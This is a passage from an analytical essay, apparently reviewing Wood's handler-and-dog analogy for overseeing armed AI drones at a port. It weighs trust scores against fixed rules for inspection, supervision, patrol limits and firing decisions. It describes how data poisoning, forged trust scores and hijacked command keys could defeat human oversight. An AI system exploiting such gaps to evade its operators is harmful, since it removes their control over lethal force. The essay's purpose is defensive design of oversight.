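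This has practical advantages over a trust score. An operator who has watched the software mistake fishing nets for weapons knows which cases to check, whereas she cannot tell from a score of 0.8 which two labels in ten are wrong. The approach also makes clear who can stop a strike. But Wood only sketches it, without an experiment to show that handlers make better decisions, and handlers can be confident in an instinct that is wrong.

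The comparison with dogs is weakest when there is an attacker. Wood acknowledges that poisoned data and electronic warfare can make AI fail in ways that dogs do not, and that one fault can spread through a network of machines. A handler's instincts come mostly from ordinary failures, but an intruder can deliberately cause one that gives no warning. A software update can also change a drone's behaviour overnight, leaving the handler with instincts based on the previous version. Unlike a dog, which may refuse a stranger holding its lead, a drone will accept commands from anyone with a valid key.

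Attachment to a machine is a further risk. Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. Someone so attached to a machine may also be slow to believe that an enemy has taken it over.

### Which decisions a score can inform

A trust score is most useful where a mistake is cheap and someone can correct it. It is a poor basis for releasing a weapon, because one wrong decision may kill people before the score changes. At the port, the division might look like this:

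| Decision | Use of a trust score | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which drone to inspect first | Start with the lowest score | The score, plus random inspections |
| How closely to supervise a drone | Add checks when its score falls or the operator seems to over-rely on it | The score, above a fixed minimum of supervision |
| Whether to believe a drone's report | Ask for a second source when its score is low | Independent evidence |
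| Whether a drone may leave the patrol zone | None | A fixed rule |
| Whether to fire | A low score can delay or block the shot, but a high score cannot permit it | The operator and headquarters, within fixed rules |
| Whether to return a drone to service after suspected tampering | None | A technician who has inspected it |

The port should let trust scores add restrictions but never remove the basic ones, so that a drone with a forged high score would still be confined to its patrol zone and need headquarters' permission. Forged low scores would remain a problem, because an attacker who lowered the scores of all forty drones at once could overwhelm the operator with checks just as the armed group's boat arrived. The port would need enough staff, or a separate radar watch, to keep working when many scores fell together.
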